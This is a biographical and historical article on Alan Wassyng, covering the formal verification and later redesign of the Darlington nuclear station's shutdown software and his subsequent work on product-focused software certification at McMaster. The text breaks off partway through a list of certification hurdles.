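# Alan Wassyng: from nuclear shutdown software to the McMaster Centre for Software Certification

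## Early career and the first verification of Darlington's shutdown software, 1970–1990

Alan Wassyng is a professor of computing and software at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. He works on safety-critical software, whose failure could cause death, injury or other serious harm, and on its certification. Certification is the judgement, usually a regulator's, that a system is safe and dependable enough to use. He came to the subject through an early and difficult case, helping to produce the evidence when Canada's nuclear regulator had to decide in 1989 whether to trust software to shut down a reactor.

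### Mathematics, then consulting

Wassyng trained as an applied mathematician at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He lists on his McMaster University page a BSc in applied mathematics and mathematics from 1970 and an honours degree in applied mathematics from 1971. His 1974 MSc thesis was on the motion of record styli and distortion in hi-fi turntables. His 1979 doctorate was on solving large systems of linear equations, with applications in boundary element methods, which compute what happens inside a region from equations on its boundary.

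In *A new method for the solution of Ax=b*, Henderson and Wassyng (1978) developed an alternative to Gauss elimination, the textbook way of solving linear equations. Their method uses zeros in the lower triangle of the matrix to save multiplications. In *Solving Ax = b*, part of the same line of research, Wassyng (1982) showed how to arrange a recently developed method so that large systems needed about a quarter of the memory of comparable procedures.

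The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's biography *Alan Wassyng* describes his later move to McMaster as a return to academic life. That implies an academic post before the consulting years, but no such post appears in the biography or on Wassyng's own page. The practical experience he lists starts in 1986, when he founded Alan Wassyng Consulting, Ltd. From 1987 to 1989 he developed an automated remote backup system for personal computers for DS Data Storage. According to a McMaster University staff profile, the client was in Toronto and the system ran over telephone modems.

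Wassyng's earlier work was not nuclear. In 1989, Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility that owned the Darlington nuclear station, hired him as a consultant for what was supposed to be six weeks. The job lasted nearly ten months, as he told the interviewers for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), the fullest account of what happened at Darlington.

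### Two ways to stop a reactor

A shutdown system monitors readings from the reactor and stops the nuclear reaction, or "trips" the reactor, if they indicate unsafe conditions. Lawford and Wassyng (2012) explain in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* that a separate, less critical computer runs the plant, on the principle that safety and control should be kept apart.

Darlington, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. SDS1 drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. SDS2 injects gadolinium nitrate solution, which also absorbs neutrons, into the moderator, the liquid that slows neutrons so that the reaction can continue. Each system has three channels that separately measure quantities such as neutron levels, pressure and coolant flow. The system acts when two of the three signal for a shutdown, so one faulty channel can neither trigger nor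 prevent one.

The designers kept the two systems as different as they could, so that a single mistake would be unlikely to disable both. SDS1 ran FORTRAN and assembler on General Automation computers and repeated its calculations about every 50 milliseconds. SDS2 ran Pascal and assembler on DEC machines, with a cycle of about 65 milliseconds. Each had to be available more than 99.9% of the time, which allowed under nine hours of downtime a year.

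Canadian shutdown systems had already used computers to monitor processes, but Darlington put the whole decision to trip into software. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1994), in *Case study*, date this design choice to 1982 and call it the first Canadian instance. The utility expected lower costs, better displays for operators and easier late design changes, and it hoped to save about C$1 million. In an undated Ontario Hydro retrospective on the project, Archinoff and Brown concluded that the savings and the flexibility had not materialised.

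### A regulator without a yardstick

In 1982 the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), Canada's nuclear regulator at the time, had no objection in principle to the new systems, provided they stayed as simple as the old ones. But the Board had never assessed such systems before. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) write in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* that this was a problem because its staff had no background in assessing safety systems run by computers.

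Inexperience was only part of the problem, because there was little established practice to learn from. There was no agreed, measurable definition of acceptable safety-critical software, and nobody could quantify the reliability of a safety system's software. Kelly, a retired utility engineer who worked on the verification and came away unimpressed, makes both points in a set of slides, *Parnas Tables*. Testing could not settle the matter either, because such a program has too many combinations of inputs to try them all, and its behaviour can depend on what it did before.

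The Board had a much smaller staff than the companies it regulated, and it normally audited how they worked rather than what they produced. In 1985 it found that the developers were not always following their own plan and had begun coding before issuing the specification. By the end of 1986 Board staff were convinced that there was a serious problem but were not sure what it was. In mid-1987 they hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Kingston, to identify it.

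Parnas concluded that nobody could properly review the software as it stood. He recommended restructuring it by information hiding, so that each likely change would affect only one module. Ontario Hydro refused, and so did Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that had developed the shutdown systems. They argued that the code had a good history and no known safety problems, that it imitated a proven hardware system at the Bruce station, and that rewriting it might introduce new faults.

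That is a reasonable engineering argument, and Nancy Leveson, the software safety researcher Ontario Hydro hired to review the code, also accepted the imitation of hardware. But the utility had weak grounds for its confidence. Its own internal review in November 1988 found that the software did not meet the original design standards. Nuclear software specialists in the United States, Britain, France and Germany had already told the Board that there might be a serious problem.

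By January 1989, rewriting the software would have caused a major delay to the station. Parnas proposed a way to examine the existing code, and the parties agreed on a procedure in May. Kelly writes that the utility accepted "reluctantly", since the process was unproven and looked long and expensive. Rick Hohendorf of Ontario Hydro described the process as an alternative to redesign. Parnas objected that he had wanted mathematical checking in any case, and that restructuring would have made the checking cheaper.

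### Parnas's scheme

The idea was to write two descriptions of what the software did in the same mathematical form, one from the engineers' intentions and one from the code, and then compare them. In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, Parnas, Asmis and Madey (1991) present systematic comparison of a program's behaviour with its engineering specification as what makes software usable in many safety-critical applications.

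AECL and Ontario Hydro began by compiling a reference document for each shutdown system from existing requirements and design papers and from what their experts knew. Each document stated the required behaviour in tabular expressions, or function tables, which define a mathematical function by listing conditions and the result for each. The style came from a US Navy project to specify the software of the A-7E aircraft, and AECL had little to go on beyond some pages sent by a member of the Board's staff. Dominic Chan of AECL led the writing for SDS1, with at most three people, and thought the exercise worthwhile for its clarity. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the material for the Board, found the tables laborious to write because they forced decisions that could be left open in English.

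A different set of analysts then worked from the code. For each subprogram they derived a program function table, which gives the subprogram's outputs purely in terms of its inputs. To do this, they replaced each intermediate variable, such as a partial sum or a flag, with an equivalent expression in the inputs and, where necessary, their previous values. Kelly illustrates the labour with an SDS1 routine that averages detector readings in groups of three. Of its 433 lines, 328 are comments and only 34 are executable, but its tables came to about 21 pages.

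According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's biography of Wassyng, he led one of the teams that turned code into tables. Craigen and colleagues name Hohendorf as the leader of the table work as a whole and mention Wassyng only as a contractor. Both accounts can be true if Wassyng's team was one of several under Hohendorf, but the biography is the only source for his leading a team.

Hohendorf's team found the work difficult. The code was still changing, so they began with the second version and then updated their tables for the third. SDS2 had its own small operating system kernel, and both systems contained assembler, which Hohendorf thought the method did not suit, though Parnas disagreed. Some of the rules seemed arbitrary to the team. Hohendorf nevertheless valued the exercise because it forced someone outside the development group to examine the code closely, which in his experience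 never otherwise happened.

A third team, led by Glenn Archinoff of Ontario Hydro and independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables. The team matched each variable in the specification with its counterpart in the software and went through the modules one at a time. Many of the specification tables described what should happen when an event occurred, and the team had to convert these into tables of conditions before comparing them. Where two tables differed mathematically, the analysts had to find out whether the difference changed the behaviour. The utility's safety division then resolved the discrepancies, and the developers changed the code only if safety was at stake.

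Finally, the companies presented the results to the Board in a walkthrough, which an independent consultant to the Board moderated. Taylor ended up writing many of the proofs himself and asked questions wherever his answers differed from the utility's.

### An invented example

The following example is made up, and it is much simpler than the real code. A trip switches on at a reading of 100 or more and switches off at 95 or less. In between it keeps whatever state it had before, which stops it from flickering when a reading hovers around the limit. With *r* for the reading, the reference document would contain this table:

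| Reading | Trip |
|---|---|
| r ≥ 100 | on |
| 95 < r < 100 | previous state |
| r ≤ 95 | off |

Lawford and Wassyng give two rules for a proper table: no two conditions may be true together, and at least one must always be true. This table meets both rules because every reading is either 95 or less, above 95 but below 100, or 100 or more, and no reading can fall in two of these ranges.

Now suppose that a programmer wrote this:

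```
excess := r - 100
if excess > 0 then trip := on
else if r <= 95 then trip := off
```

The analyst who derives the program function table gets rid of `excess` by substitution, since `excess > 0` just means that *r* is more than 100. If neither branch runs, the trip keeps its old value. So the code's table is:

| Reading | Trip |
|---|---|
| r > 100 | on |
| 95 < r ≤ 100 | previous state |
| r ≤ 95 | off |

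This is a proper table too. It has no gaps and no overlaps, and someone reading it on its own would have no reason to complain. The error appears only when the comparison team puts the two side by side and splits the readings wherever either table has a boundary:

| Reading | Reference document | Code |
|---|---|---|
| r ≤ 95 | off | off |
| 95 < r < 100 | previous state | previous state |
| r = 100 | on | previous state |
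| r > 100 | on | on |

The two disagree only when the reading is exactly 100 and the trip was previously off. A tester who tried only 99 and 101 would miss the fault, as would one who lowered the reading from 105 to 100, because the trip would already be on. Engineers would then have to judge whether the fault matters. If the sensor delivers whole numbers, the code trips one unit late, which may or may not be within the safety margin.

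Parnas used a comparison with a trip level to illustrate how loose the original Darlington specification was, so the example is at least close to the real problem. The dependence on previous state was also an issue. The parties argued over whether to restart the shutdown software periodically to limit the length of the histories that testers had to consider. The developers did so to some extent.

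### Size, cost and errors

Most of the people who have written about the verification had a stake in it. Archinoff, Hohendorf, Wassyng and two colleagues had done the analysis for the utility before publishing their 1990 paper. Parnas and his co-authors wrote from the regulator's side. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston were outsiders who interviewed both sides in 1992, though the Board paid for Craigen's share of the study and the participants reviewed the drafts. Kelly's slides, the most hostile of these accounts, are also by an insider.

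Accounts differ on how much code there was. The 1990 paper, as quoted by Craigen and colleagues, gives about 20,000 lines of high-level language and 6,000 of assembler for the two systems together. The first figure is usually split into 7,000 lines of FORTRAN for SDS1 and 13,000 of Pascal for SDS2. When Craigen and colleagues asked for a count of SDS1 that separated code from comments, they got 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembler, along with nearly 20,000 lines of comments. The programs were small by any of these counts, but the specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders.

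The walkthroughs took an estimated 35 person-years. At the peak, 25 to 30 people worked on them, almost entirely by hand, using Microsoft Excel to draw the tables. The procedure kept changing, and completion was always "two weeks away". Kelly remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

The sources give very different cost figures. Craigen and colleagues report that the shutdown computers cost about $16 million including hardware, a quarter of which, $4 million, went to verification. Kelly gives more than $18 million in one place and upwards of $30 million in another. The $4 million figure looks sounder, because spread over 35 person-years it comes to about $114,000 a person-year, a believable rate. Kelly's $18 million comes from multiplying 60 by 60 by 52 by $100, apparently 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. That is a much larger workforce than the interviewees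 described, though the figure may also cover work that they left out.

The delay probably cost more than the verification. Craigen and colleagues estimated that it lasted at least two or three months and perhaps as long as a year, with interest of $20 million a month. Parnas noted that Darlington also had trouble with vibration and bearings, so the software did not cause all of the station's lateness.

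These accounts include no count of the discrepancies found during the verification, although the Board kept a list. Chan recalled no major ones. Parnas recalled a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that was found in this review after all the earlier tests and reviews had missed it. The developers corrected it. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained in 1992 that nobody had discovered any safety-related problem. Craigen and colleagues did not accept this. They record safety-related discrepancies in an earlier version of the software, and code changes in a few instances where safety was an issue. A separate fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a possible accident to its causes in the code, found no error that could lead to a hazard but prompted 42 changes.

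Kelly concludes that the money bought no increase in safety. He complains that the formal process ignored the operating system kernel, the compiler and timing, while being wildly rigorous about the symbols. He is partly right, since a table derived from source code can't show whether the compiler translated that code correctly. But besides checking the tables, the teams ran several kinds of testing, including random testing on site, carried out a hazard analysis, and examined the asynchronous processes separately. If Parnas is right about the major error, Kelly's claim of "no increase in safety" is too strong.

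The expense is harder to defend, and the dispute over it has never been fully settled. Parnas thought a rewrite would have cut the verification time. The utility and AECL denied that their refusal to use information hiding had caused the difficulty, and Leveson sided with them. Lawford and Wassyng argue more broadly that any formal method would have been hard to apply to finished software that wasn't written with verification in mind.

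### A licence with a condition

The teams inspected SDS1 from August to November 1989, and the Board then allowed the station to operate at very low power. (Craigen and colleagues give the limit as 1% in one chronology and 11% in another.) The teams inspected SDS2 in January and February 1990, and the licence for full power followed. Everyone involved, including Parnas, believed the system deserved the licence.

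The approval was provisional. In its letter of 23 February 1990, the Board told Ontario Hydro that the software, "while acceptable for the present, is unsuitable in the longer term". The Board was worried about maintenance. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, because the Board saw no way to judge the safety of even a modest change without repeating the entire verification. Ontario Hydro would have to redesign the software, but first someone had to define acceptable software in writing. The Board gave the utility until 30 April to propose how to do this.

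## Redesigning the shutdown software, 1990–2002

The Board wanted shutdown software that engineers could change without repeating the whole verification. The software would have to change over the decades, if only because the hardware it ran on would wear out. Ontario Hydro and AECL developed a new method for writing such software and then used it to rewrite the software for both shutdown systems. Wassyng and Lawford (2010), in *Integrated software methodologies*, date the redesign to 1994–2002.

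### A standard and the people behind it

The work began with a series of "shutdown system studies" on questions left over from the first project, including which programming languages to use, how to replace hardware that was already old, and how to make the two systems deliberately different. The studies led to a method and a standard for CANDU reactors, the Canadian design in use at Darlington. The release sheet of the CANDU Computer Systems Engineering Centre of Excellence's *Standard for Software Engineering of Safety Critical Software* (1999) dates the original version to December 1990, ten months after the Board's letter. The standard's first principle, which Lawford and Wassyng quote, is that required behaviour "shall be documented using mathematical functions".

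Detailed procedures under the standard covered each activity, from hazard analysis to code review. They explained why to do each thing as well as what to do, and many software engineers objected that a standard should cover only the "what". The Board's staff followed the drafting, with Parnas as a consultant throughout. Lawford (2015) writes in *Qualification of PVS for Systematic Design Verification of a Nuclear Shutdown System* that the utility and the Board agreed in advance on an acceptable process and on the evidence needed for a licence. In 1989 they had settled these matters after the software was written, while the station waited.

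The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's biography describes Wassyng as a senior member of the team that developed the method and carried out the redesign. His McMaster University profile calls him a key member of the team for the SDS1 software. Both descriptions probably come from Wassyng himself, as such notes usually do. The project's documents are firmer evidence. Wassyng is the named author of two SDS1 procedures, one for documenting the requirements of the trip computer, which decides whether to shut the reactor down, and one for documenting its design. Paul Joannou is the first listed author of the standard, and Greg Moum wrote the procedure for verifying designs. Mark Lawford, Wassyng's co-author on most of the papers about the project, arrived in 1997.

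### Requirements that engineers could read

The new method kept the tabular expressions of 1989 but had them written before the code. Nuclear engineers had to be able to read the tables, since only they could judge whether the behaviour described was right for the reactor. Lawford and Wassyng make this readability the first priority in choosing any formal method. They add that the Board had not forced the utility to write its requirements mathematically.

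Wassyng and Lawford (2005), in *Software tools for safety-critical software development*, describe requirements in which time advances in arbitrarily short ticks. At each tick, every output is a function of the current readings and some remembered values, usually from the previous tick. The trip for excessive neutron power, for example, depends on 18 sensors. One table defines when a sensor registers a trip, and another combines the sensor trips into a trip for the whole parameter. Where a formula would have made a table hard to read, the team used a phrase such as "Watchdog test active" and defined it mathematically elsewhere.

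The team also recorded the reasons for its design decisions. Before the redesign, a separate project had tried to document the rationale for the existing software, but some decisions were 15 to 20 years old and their reasons had been lost. Without a record, the engineers gave the button that enables the communications link the same "debounce" delay as the other buttons, which filters out electrical flicker when someone presses a button. The delay complicated the communications software.

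### Planning for change

Information hiding, which the two companies had refused to apply to the old code, became the basis of the new design. The requirements listed likely and unlikely changes, and the designers added their own and assigned each likely change to a single module. Hardware-hiding modules, for instance, contain whatever is specific to a sensor or an output device, so engineers can replace the device without changing the rest of the program.

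The SDS1 trip computer had 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Its software had 60 modules and 280 access programs, the subprograms that other modules may call. Lawford and Wassyng give its length as 40,000 lines including comments, about 33,000 of them FORTRAN and the rest assembler. Craigen and colleagues obtained a count of about 22,500 lines for the first SDS1 program, so the new one was probably longer, although the lines may have been counted differently.

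Trip levels are an obvious candidate for change, and the method dealt with them by giving constants a permitted range. The analysts then proved their results for the whole range. The invented trip from the 1989 example shows how this works. It switched on at 100 or more and off at 95 or less. Now replace 100 with a constant *k*, which may be anything from 98 to 104:

| Reading | Trip |
|---|---|
| r ≥ k | on |
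| 95 < r < k | previous state |
| r ≤ 95 | off |

Every reading falls in at least one row. No reading falls in two rows if *k* is greater than 95, which it always is because its lowest permitted value is 98. If the code also compares the reading with *k* and with 95, its table will match this one for every permitted *k*. Engineers can therefore raise the setpoint from 100 to 102 without a new proof, because the old proof didn't depend on the setpoint being 100.

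Lowering the "on" level to 94, however, would make the table contradict itself, because a reading of 94.5 would be above that level and below the level for "off". Since 94 is outside the range, the analysts would know to check again. The proof shows only that the software matches the requirements, and somebody still has to decide whether 102 is a safe level at which to trip the reactor.

Another rule required each subprogram to get all its inputs, then process them, then set its outputs. This matters most for values that change by themselves, such as timers. If a subprogram checks twice whether three seconds have passed, the timer might show 2.99 at the first check and 3.01 at the second. The program would then act as if the time both had and had not run out, and no table with a single timer value could describe the result. Reading the timer once and storing the value removes the problem.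 Lawford and Wassyng write that without this rule it may be impossible to verify such code formally.

### Two proofs in place of one

In 1989 the analysts had gone from code to something close to requirements in a single step, which Wassyng and his colleagues concluded was too big. The redesign used two smaller steps. One team compared the design with the requirements, then the verifiers compared the code with the design. If both comparisons succeed, the code meets the requirements. The testers also checked the code directly against the requirements.

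For the design, the team used the four-variable model of Parnas and Madey, which separates quantities in the plant from quantities in the computer:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | monitored quantities in the plant, such as a temperature |
| C | controlled quantities in the plant, such as a trip signal |
| I | the inputs as the computer receives them |
| O | the outputs as the computer produces them |
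| REQ | the requirements: what C should be, given M |
| IN | the input hardware, which turns M into I |
| SOF | the software, which turns I into O |
| OUT | the output hardware, which turns O into C |

M and C include whatever history matters. The proof obligation, meaning the statement that the verifiers have to prove, is

OUT(SOF(IN(M))) = REQ(M)

The sensors, the software and the output devices together must do what the engineers asked for. Wassyng and Lawford warn in the 2010 paper that proving this directly takes far too long even for small problems.

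In 1993 the team worked around the problem by dividing the software into three parts. SOFin converts raw inputs back into approximately the original plant quantities, SOFreq computes the results from those quantities, and SOFout converts the results for the output hardware. Lawford and Wassyng give the example of a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin. A sensor turns it into 3.4 volts, a 12-bit converter turns that into a count of 2,785, and SOFin turns the count into 500 kelvin. SOFreq can then work in kelvin, the unit used in the requirements.

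Let AbstM be the function from real plant quantities to the software's version of them, and let AbstC do the same for the controlled quantities. The verifiers now have three smaller statements to prove:

- Input: SOFin(IN(M)) = AbstM(M)
- Behaviour: SOFreq(AbstM(M)) = AbstC(REQ(M))
- Output: OUT(SOFout(AbstC(C))) = C

The original obligation follows by substitution. OUT(SOFout(SOFreq(SOFin(IN(M))))) equals OUT(SOFout(SOFreq(AbstM(M)))) by the input statement. This equals OUT(SOFout(AbstC(REQ(M)))) by the behaviour statement, which equals REQ(M) by the output statement.

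The output statement also prevents someone from choosing an AbstC that maps every result to the same value, which would make the behaviour statement hold even for software that did nothing useful. The output statement could not be satisfied everywhere, but it applied to most of the safety-critical requirements.

The equations are idealised because they require exact equality, so 500.3 does not count as 500. In practice, the engineers specified exact behaviour and then allowed tolerances around it. In *Practical Application of Functional and Relational Methods for the Specification and Verification*, Lawford, McDougall and colleagues extended the model to eight variables to account for these tolerances.

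The requirements divided the behaviour so that people could understand it, while the designers divided it to make changes and timing manageable, and the pieces did not match. The designers therefore wrote supplementary function tables, which restated the requirements, divided the same way as the design. "Watchdog test active", for example, became three functions because a designer wanted to separate the triggering of a timer from the rest of the logic. The verifiers could then check the design one block at a time, and afterwards prove that the restated requirements were equivalent to the originals.

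### What the computer proved and what people proved

A purpose-built tool read the requirements, the design and a cross-reference between them, most of which verifiers wrote by hand. All three were in Microsoft Word documents, the format the whole project used. The tool then generated theorems for PVS, a theorem prover from the American research institute SRI International. According to Lawford and Wassyng, the tool and PVS verified roughly 70% of more than 200 blocks.

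The verifiers wrote careful arguments by hand for the remaining blocks, which depended on timing or on the main program's order of execution. They also handled tolerances and fixed-point rounding manually. The budget did not cover tools for these tasks, and the regulator did not ask for any.

The team also did by hand everything the formal tools did. Canadian nuclear practice allowed a tool to be used without this manual check only if its makers had built it as rigorously as the shutdown software or could show its reliability from extensive use. A tool made for one project met neither condition. Wassyng and Lawford concede in the 2005 paper that the duplication cancelled much of the cost savings, though they think it still improved quality.

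The tools were most clearly useful after a revision. Rerunning the proofs and producing the records that the regulator wanted had taken a couple of days of tedious work. Once the team had scripted this work, it ran overnight after each revision, and the failed proofs showed where the revision mattered. This was close to what the Board had wanted in 1990, although a person still had to deal with failed proofs and with blocks that PVS could not handle.

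Checking the code against the design was easier, because programmers had translated the design tables almost mechanically into FORTRAN 66, the only version of FORTRAN with a compiler for the machine. A verifier turned each subprogram back into a table and compared the two. Verifiers spent most of their time listing and classifying the variables, which took 10 to 15 times as long as analysing behaviour according to the 2005 paper and five to eight times as long according to the 2010 paper. A simple tool for this task cut the time needed to prepare the code verification document from about three months to less than one.

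### Auditing a slice

The Board's staff chose a slice of the finished product and walked through it with the developers, rather than repeating all this work. Wassyng and colleagues argue that if the people and the process have already passed inspection, a representative slice should be enough to judge the correctness of the whole system, because developers who cannot predict which slice will be chosen have to do everything properly.

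Suppose a system has 200 blocks and the inspectors choose 20 at random. If 20 of the 200 are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is about 89%, but if only one is faulty, the chance is 10%. Finding no faults in the slice is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness but weak evidence against a single serious mistake. Confidence that there is no such mistake has to come from the verification, and inspecting the slice helps show whether the developers did the verification as they described it.

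Even this much depends on the developers having worked the same way throughout. At Darlington they had not quite done so, since people alone had verified the blocks that involved timing. An inspector would do better to sample those blocks more heavily than to look for a typical slice. Any slice could also miss a fault that appears only when many parts run together. The blocks that PVS covered needed little sampling because, as Lawford and Wassyng point out, a regulator can "audit everything" by rerunning the tools.

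### The participants' lessons, and a view from outside

In *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (2003), Wassyng and Lawford look back on thirteen years of work on the shutdown systems and describe how they adapted academic notations for industrial use. Wassyng and colleagues drew further lessons in a 2011 paper, where they call people, process and product the tripod of certification. They write that a regulator needs confidence in all three but need not examine them equally. It might, for example, audit the product and leave people and process to a third party. They also want regulators to have enough expertise to argue with a company on equal terms.

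They emphasized keeping safety systems separate from control systems above all. By 2011 the nuclear industry was pressing to relax this rule, and they wrote that the public and regulators "cannot and should not support such moves", because a combined system would be too complex for anyone to guarantee. That is plausible, but the Darlington project wasn't a test of it, since the first version of the shutdown software was also separate from the control computer and still proved very hard to verify.

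These judgements come from people who built the system, and the papers from 2005 to 2012 give neither the cost of the redesign nor a record of faults found in service. The New Technology Award that Wassyng shared in 1995, for "Development of Safety-Critical Software Engineering Technology", came from the utility itself, Ontario Hydro, years before the redesign was finished. Kelly, the retired engineer who dismissed the first verification as a waste, does agree with Wassyng and Lawford that formal methods are affordable only with tools.

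The closest thing to an outside assessment concerns a related system in South Korea. According to the McMaster profile, Wassyng worked on real-time control and monitoring systems at Ontario's Pickering station in the early 1990s and consulted for AECL on SDS2 for the Wolsong reactor from 1992 to 1994. Kim, Stringer-Calvert and Cha (2002), in *Formal Verification of Functional Properties of an SCR-Style Software Requirements Specification*, studied the Wolsong requirements, 374 pages of tables in much the same style as Darlington's. Four people had spent about 80 staff hours in meetings comparing the first release with an English description of the system, and had found 17 trivial errors.

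Kim and colleagues translated the tables for one of the system's trips into PVS and tried to prove that they matched the English. One proof failed, revealing a discrepancy that the inspectors had missed. According to the English, a delayed trip, once it had occurred, would last for one second, but this followed from the tables only if one also assumed that reactor power was at least 80% of full power and that a trip had been pending.

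The result favours machine checking, although two of the three researchers, Kim and Stringer-Calvert, were affiliated with SRI, which makes PVS. It also exposes a limit of the Darlington proofs, which took REQ as given. If the engineers had misread their own intentions when they filled in the requirements tables, the design and code could have matched the tables and still been wrong. To catch such errors, the method relied on hazard analysis, testing and engineers who could read the tables.

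### Is the method still in use?

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's biography, the method, "slightly modified, is still in use today". The page mentions the carmaker Stellantis, so it was written or revised in 2020 or later. It was last reviewed in April 2024, but it is only a biographical note.

The standard's later use is better documented. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Regulatory perspectives on software for nuclear applications* (2010) lists Revision 2. CSA's *Qualification of digital hardware and software for use in instrumentation and control* (2015), a Canadian national standard that CSA reaffirmed in 2020, cites Revision 3. Canada's nuclear industry was thus still working with a descendant of the 1990 standard thirty years later. Ontario Power Generation, which took over Ontario Hydro's power stations in 1999, probably still follows the full method of tables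 and proofs, but the only evidence for this is the biography.

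## The move to McMaster and the founding of two certification bodies

Wassyng joined McMaster before he had finished working on the Darlington redesign. His McMaster page lists a course there on choosing programming languages in 2000–2001, and consulting for the utility until 2002. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he ran his consulting business for 15 years before joining the Department of Computing and Software. Counting from 1986, he would have joined in 2001, so either the 15 years is a round figure or he taught part-time before that.

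From 2007 he taught a graduate course on specifying and verifying timing in real-time systems, which the Darlington tools could not handle. After helping to get one system past the regulator at Darlington, he also researched the more general question of what any regulator should look for before approving safety-critical software.

### Lawford and Maibaum

Mark Lawford arrived at McMaster before Wassyng. According to his own page, *Mark Lawford*, he completed a doctorate in the University of Toronto's systems control group in February 1997 and started as a contractor on the Darlington redesign the following month. He joined McMaster as an assistant professor in August 1998. At Darlington he helped automate the comparison of the design with the requirements, for which he shared an Ontario Hydro award in 1999, according to a McMaster University profile. His collaboration with Wassyng thus began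 at Darlington, and the dblp bibliography lists their first joint paper in 2003.

Tom Maibaum, a theorist of formal specification, held the Canada Research Chair in Foundations of Software Engineering at McMaster. He and Armando Haeberer had written about how engineering knowledge differs from scientific knowledge, and what would make software development a branch of engineering. He began working with Wassyng on certification in mid-2005, when they started a "Certification Initiative" with Lawford and Ryszard Janicki at McMaster's Software Quality Research Laboratory. The four soon recruited researchers from other Canadian universities, Italy and the US Naval Research Laboratory, as well as Brian Larson of the pacemaker manufacturer Boston Scientific.

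### The argument against certifying the process

*A Product-Focused Approach to Software Certification* (Maibaum and Wassyng, 2008) starts from the claim that companies making critical products cannot be left to regulate themselves. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010), a workshop paper from 2008 that was published later, gives the fuller argument.

They ask the reader to imagine a government certifying baby walkers the way governments certify software. The manufacturer would send in its requirements, its design, reviews of both, a list of materials, a test plan and the results, and officials would judge whether the company had worked carefully. Real regulators publish tests for baby walkers and run them. One test in the American standard measures the force needed to tip a walker that has hit an obstacle, and another simulates a child leaning out. Neither would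 show whether a baby might fall down the stairs, so the standard also tests the walker in motion.

A pacemaker, however, has to satisfy generic standards for software development. Wassyng and his co-authors complain that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a good development process but gives no objective criteria for judging the resulting software. They compare this to trying someone for murder "based solely on circumstantial evidence". They prefer the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, because it places more emphasis on measurement, though it also prescribes the process in detail.

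Their main objection is that a good process offers only a statistical guarantee. Suppose a company's process produces 99 safe programs out of every 100. A regulator who examines only the process has the same grounds for approving the dangerous program as the other 99, so somebody has to examine the programs themselves to find it.

Fenton and Neil (1998) had already complained that software standards almost entirely neglected the product, and that there was no agreement that the processes they required were good. Participants at a 2004 US National Academies workshop reached some consensus that certification needs evidence about both the product and the process, with process evidence secondary. Others had therefore made the same diagnosis as the McMaster group, which went further than most in trying to work out what a product-focused regime would need.

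### What would replace it

Wassyng and colleagues want certification to be a form of measurement, in which an assessor would measure agreed attributes of the product and reach a verdict by an agreed rule. The product would include the requirements, the design, the code, and the reports of verification and testing, as well as the running program, so an assessor could rerun the tests or check the proofs with a proof checker.

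To decide which documents a developer must supply, the group borrowed an idea from Parnas and Paul Clements, who had advised developers to "fake" a rational design process by writing the documents that such a process would have produced. Regulators would define an idealised process and ask for its documents. They would then judge those documents and the software, and ignore how well the developers had worked.

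There was no consensus on which measurements of software were essential, and nobody knew which would reveal anything about dependability. The authors admit that software engineers turned to process partly because it was easier to evaluate. Testing could not make up for the lack of measurements because software lacks continuity. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program can fail at a single value, as the invented reactor trip did.

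This weakens the baby walker analogy. A few well-chosen tests reveal a lot about a baby walker because it is a simple physical object. The analogy makes a good case for wanting such tests for pacemaker software, but it gives no reason to think anyone could write them. A product standard also doesn't help if the product is a bad idea. Canada banned baby walkers altogether, and the paper itself cites the ban to show that focusing on the product is no panacea.

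Maibaum's theoretical work supplied part of an answer by separating questions that mathematics can settle from questions that need experiment. A proof can settle whether a design meets its specification, because both are written down. Whether the specification describes what a patient or a reactor needs is a question about the world, so testing can support an answer but never prove it. Certifiers therefore need both proofs and tests, and have to know which of them bears on each claim.

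The paper also draws on the historian of engineering Walter Vincenti, who distinguished "normal" design from radical design. In normal design, engineers know from the start how the device works and what its usual features are. Standards for a specific product seem to depend on that knowledge. A regulator can write tests for pacemakers because one pacemaker is much like another, but would struggle to write them for the first system of its kind, as Darlington's shutdown software was in Canada. The authors expected certification methods to be specific to a field, and perhaps to a product.

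### People and process again

Most of this argument is compatible with the tripod of people, process and product that Wassyng and colleagues drew from Darlington in 2011. In 2008 the same three authors had rejected process evidence as insufficient, but it could still be useful.

The two papers do conflict over the idealised process. A regulator who ignores how the developers really worked cannot rely on auditing part of the product, as the Board's staff did at Darlington, and has to examine all of it. That is usually too expensive, so the 2011 position is more practical. The 2008 paper partly concedes this, since its open research questions include when assessing the process can safely replace assessing the product.

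### The Software Certification Consortium

In 2007 the McMaster researchers and Larson led the formation of the Software Certification Consortium (SCC), a group of researchers, regulators and companies. *A Software Certification Consortium and its Top 9 Hurdles* (Hatcliff, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2009) describes the group's first two meetings, in Washington in August and in Minneapolis in December. Wassyng has chaired the SCC's steering committee from the start, according to McSCert, the certification centre he later helped to found. Richard Chapman, an FDA official, was on the early committee, but no regulator or company formally endorsed the consortium.

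The SCC set out to improve the scientific understanding of certification and to promote affordable, product-focused standards. It also aimed to bring formal methods into certification, persuade governments and industry that such standards were necessary, and coordinate work on them. It chose medical devices, nuclear power, cars and aerospace because their regulation ranged from light (cars) to heavy (nuclear).

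At the December meeting, everyone had to complete the sentence "Software certification is hard because . . .". The group boiled the answers down to nine hurdles and voted on the most important. The first four are in order of priority, and the rest are unranked:

1. Developers do not know what regulators expect, and the consultants they pay to find out are often wrong.
2. There is no clear definition of evidence, or of how to evaluate and combine it.
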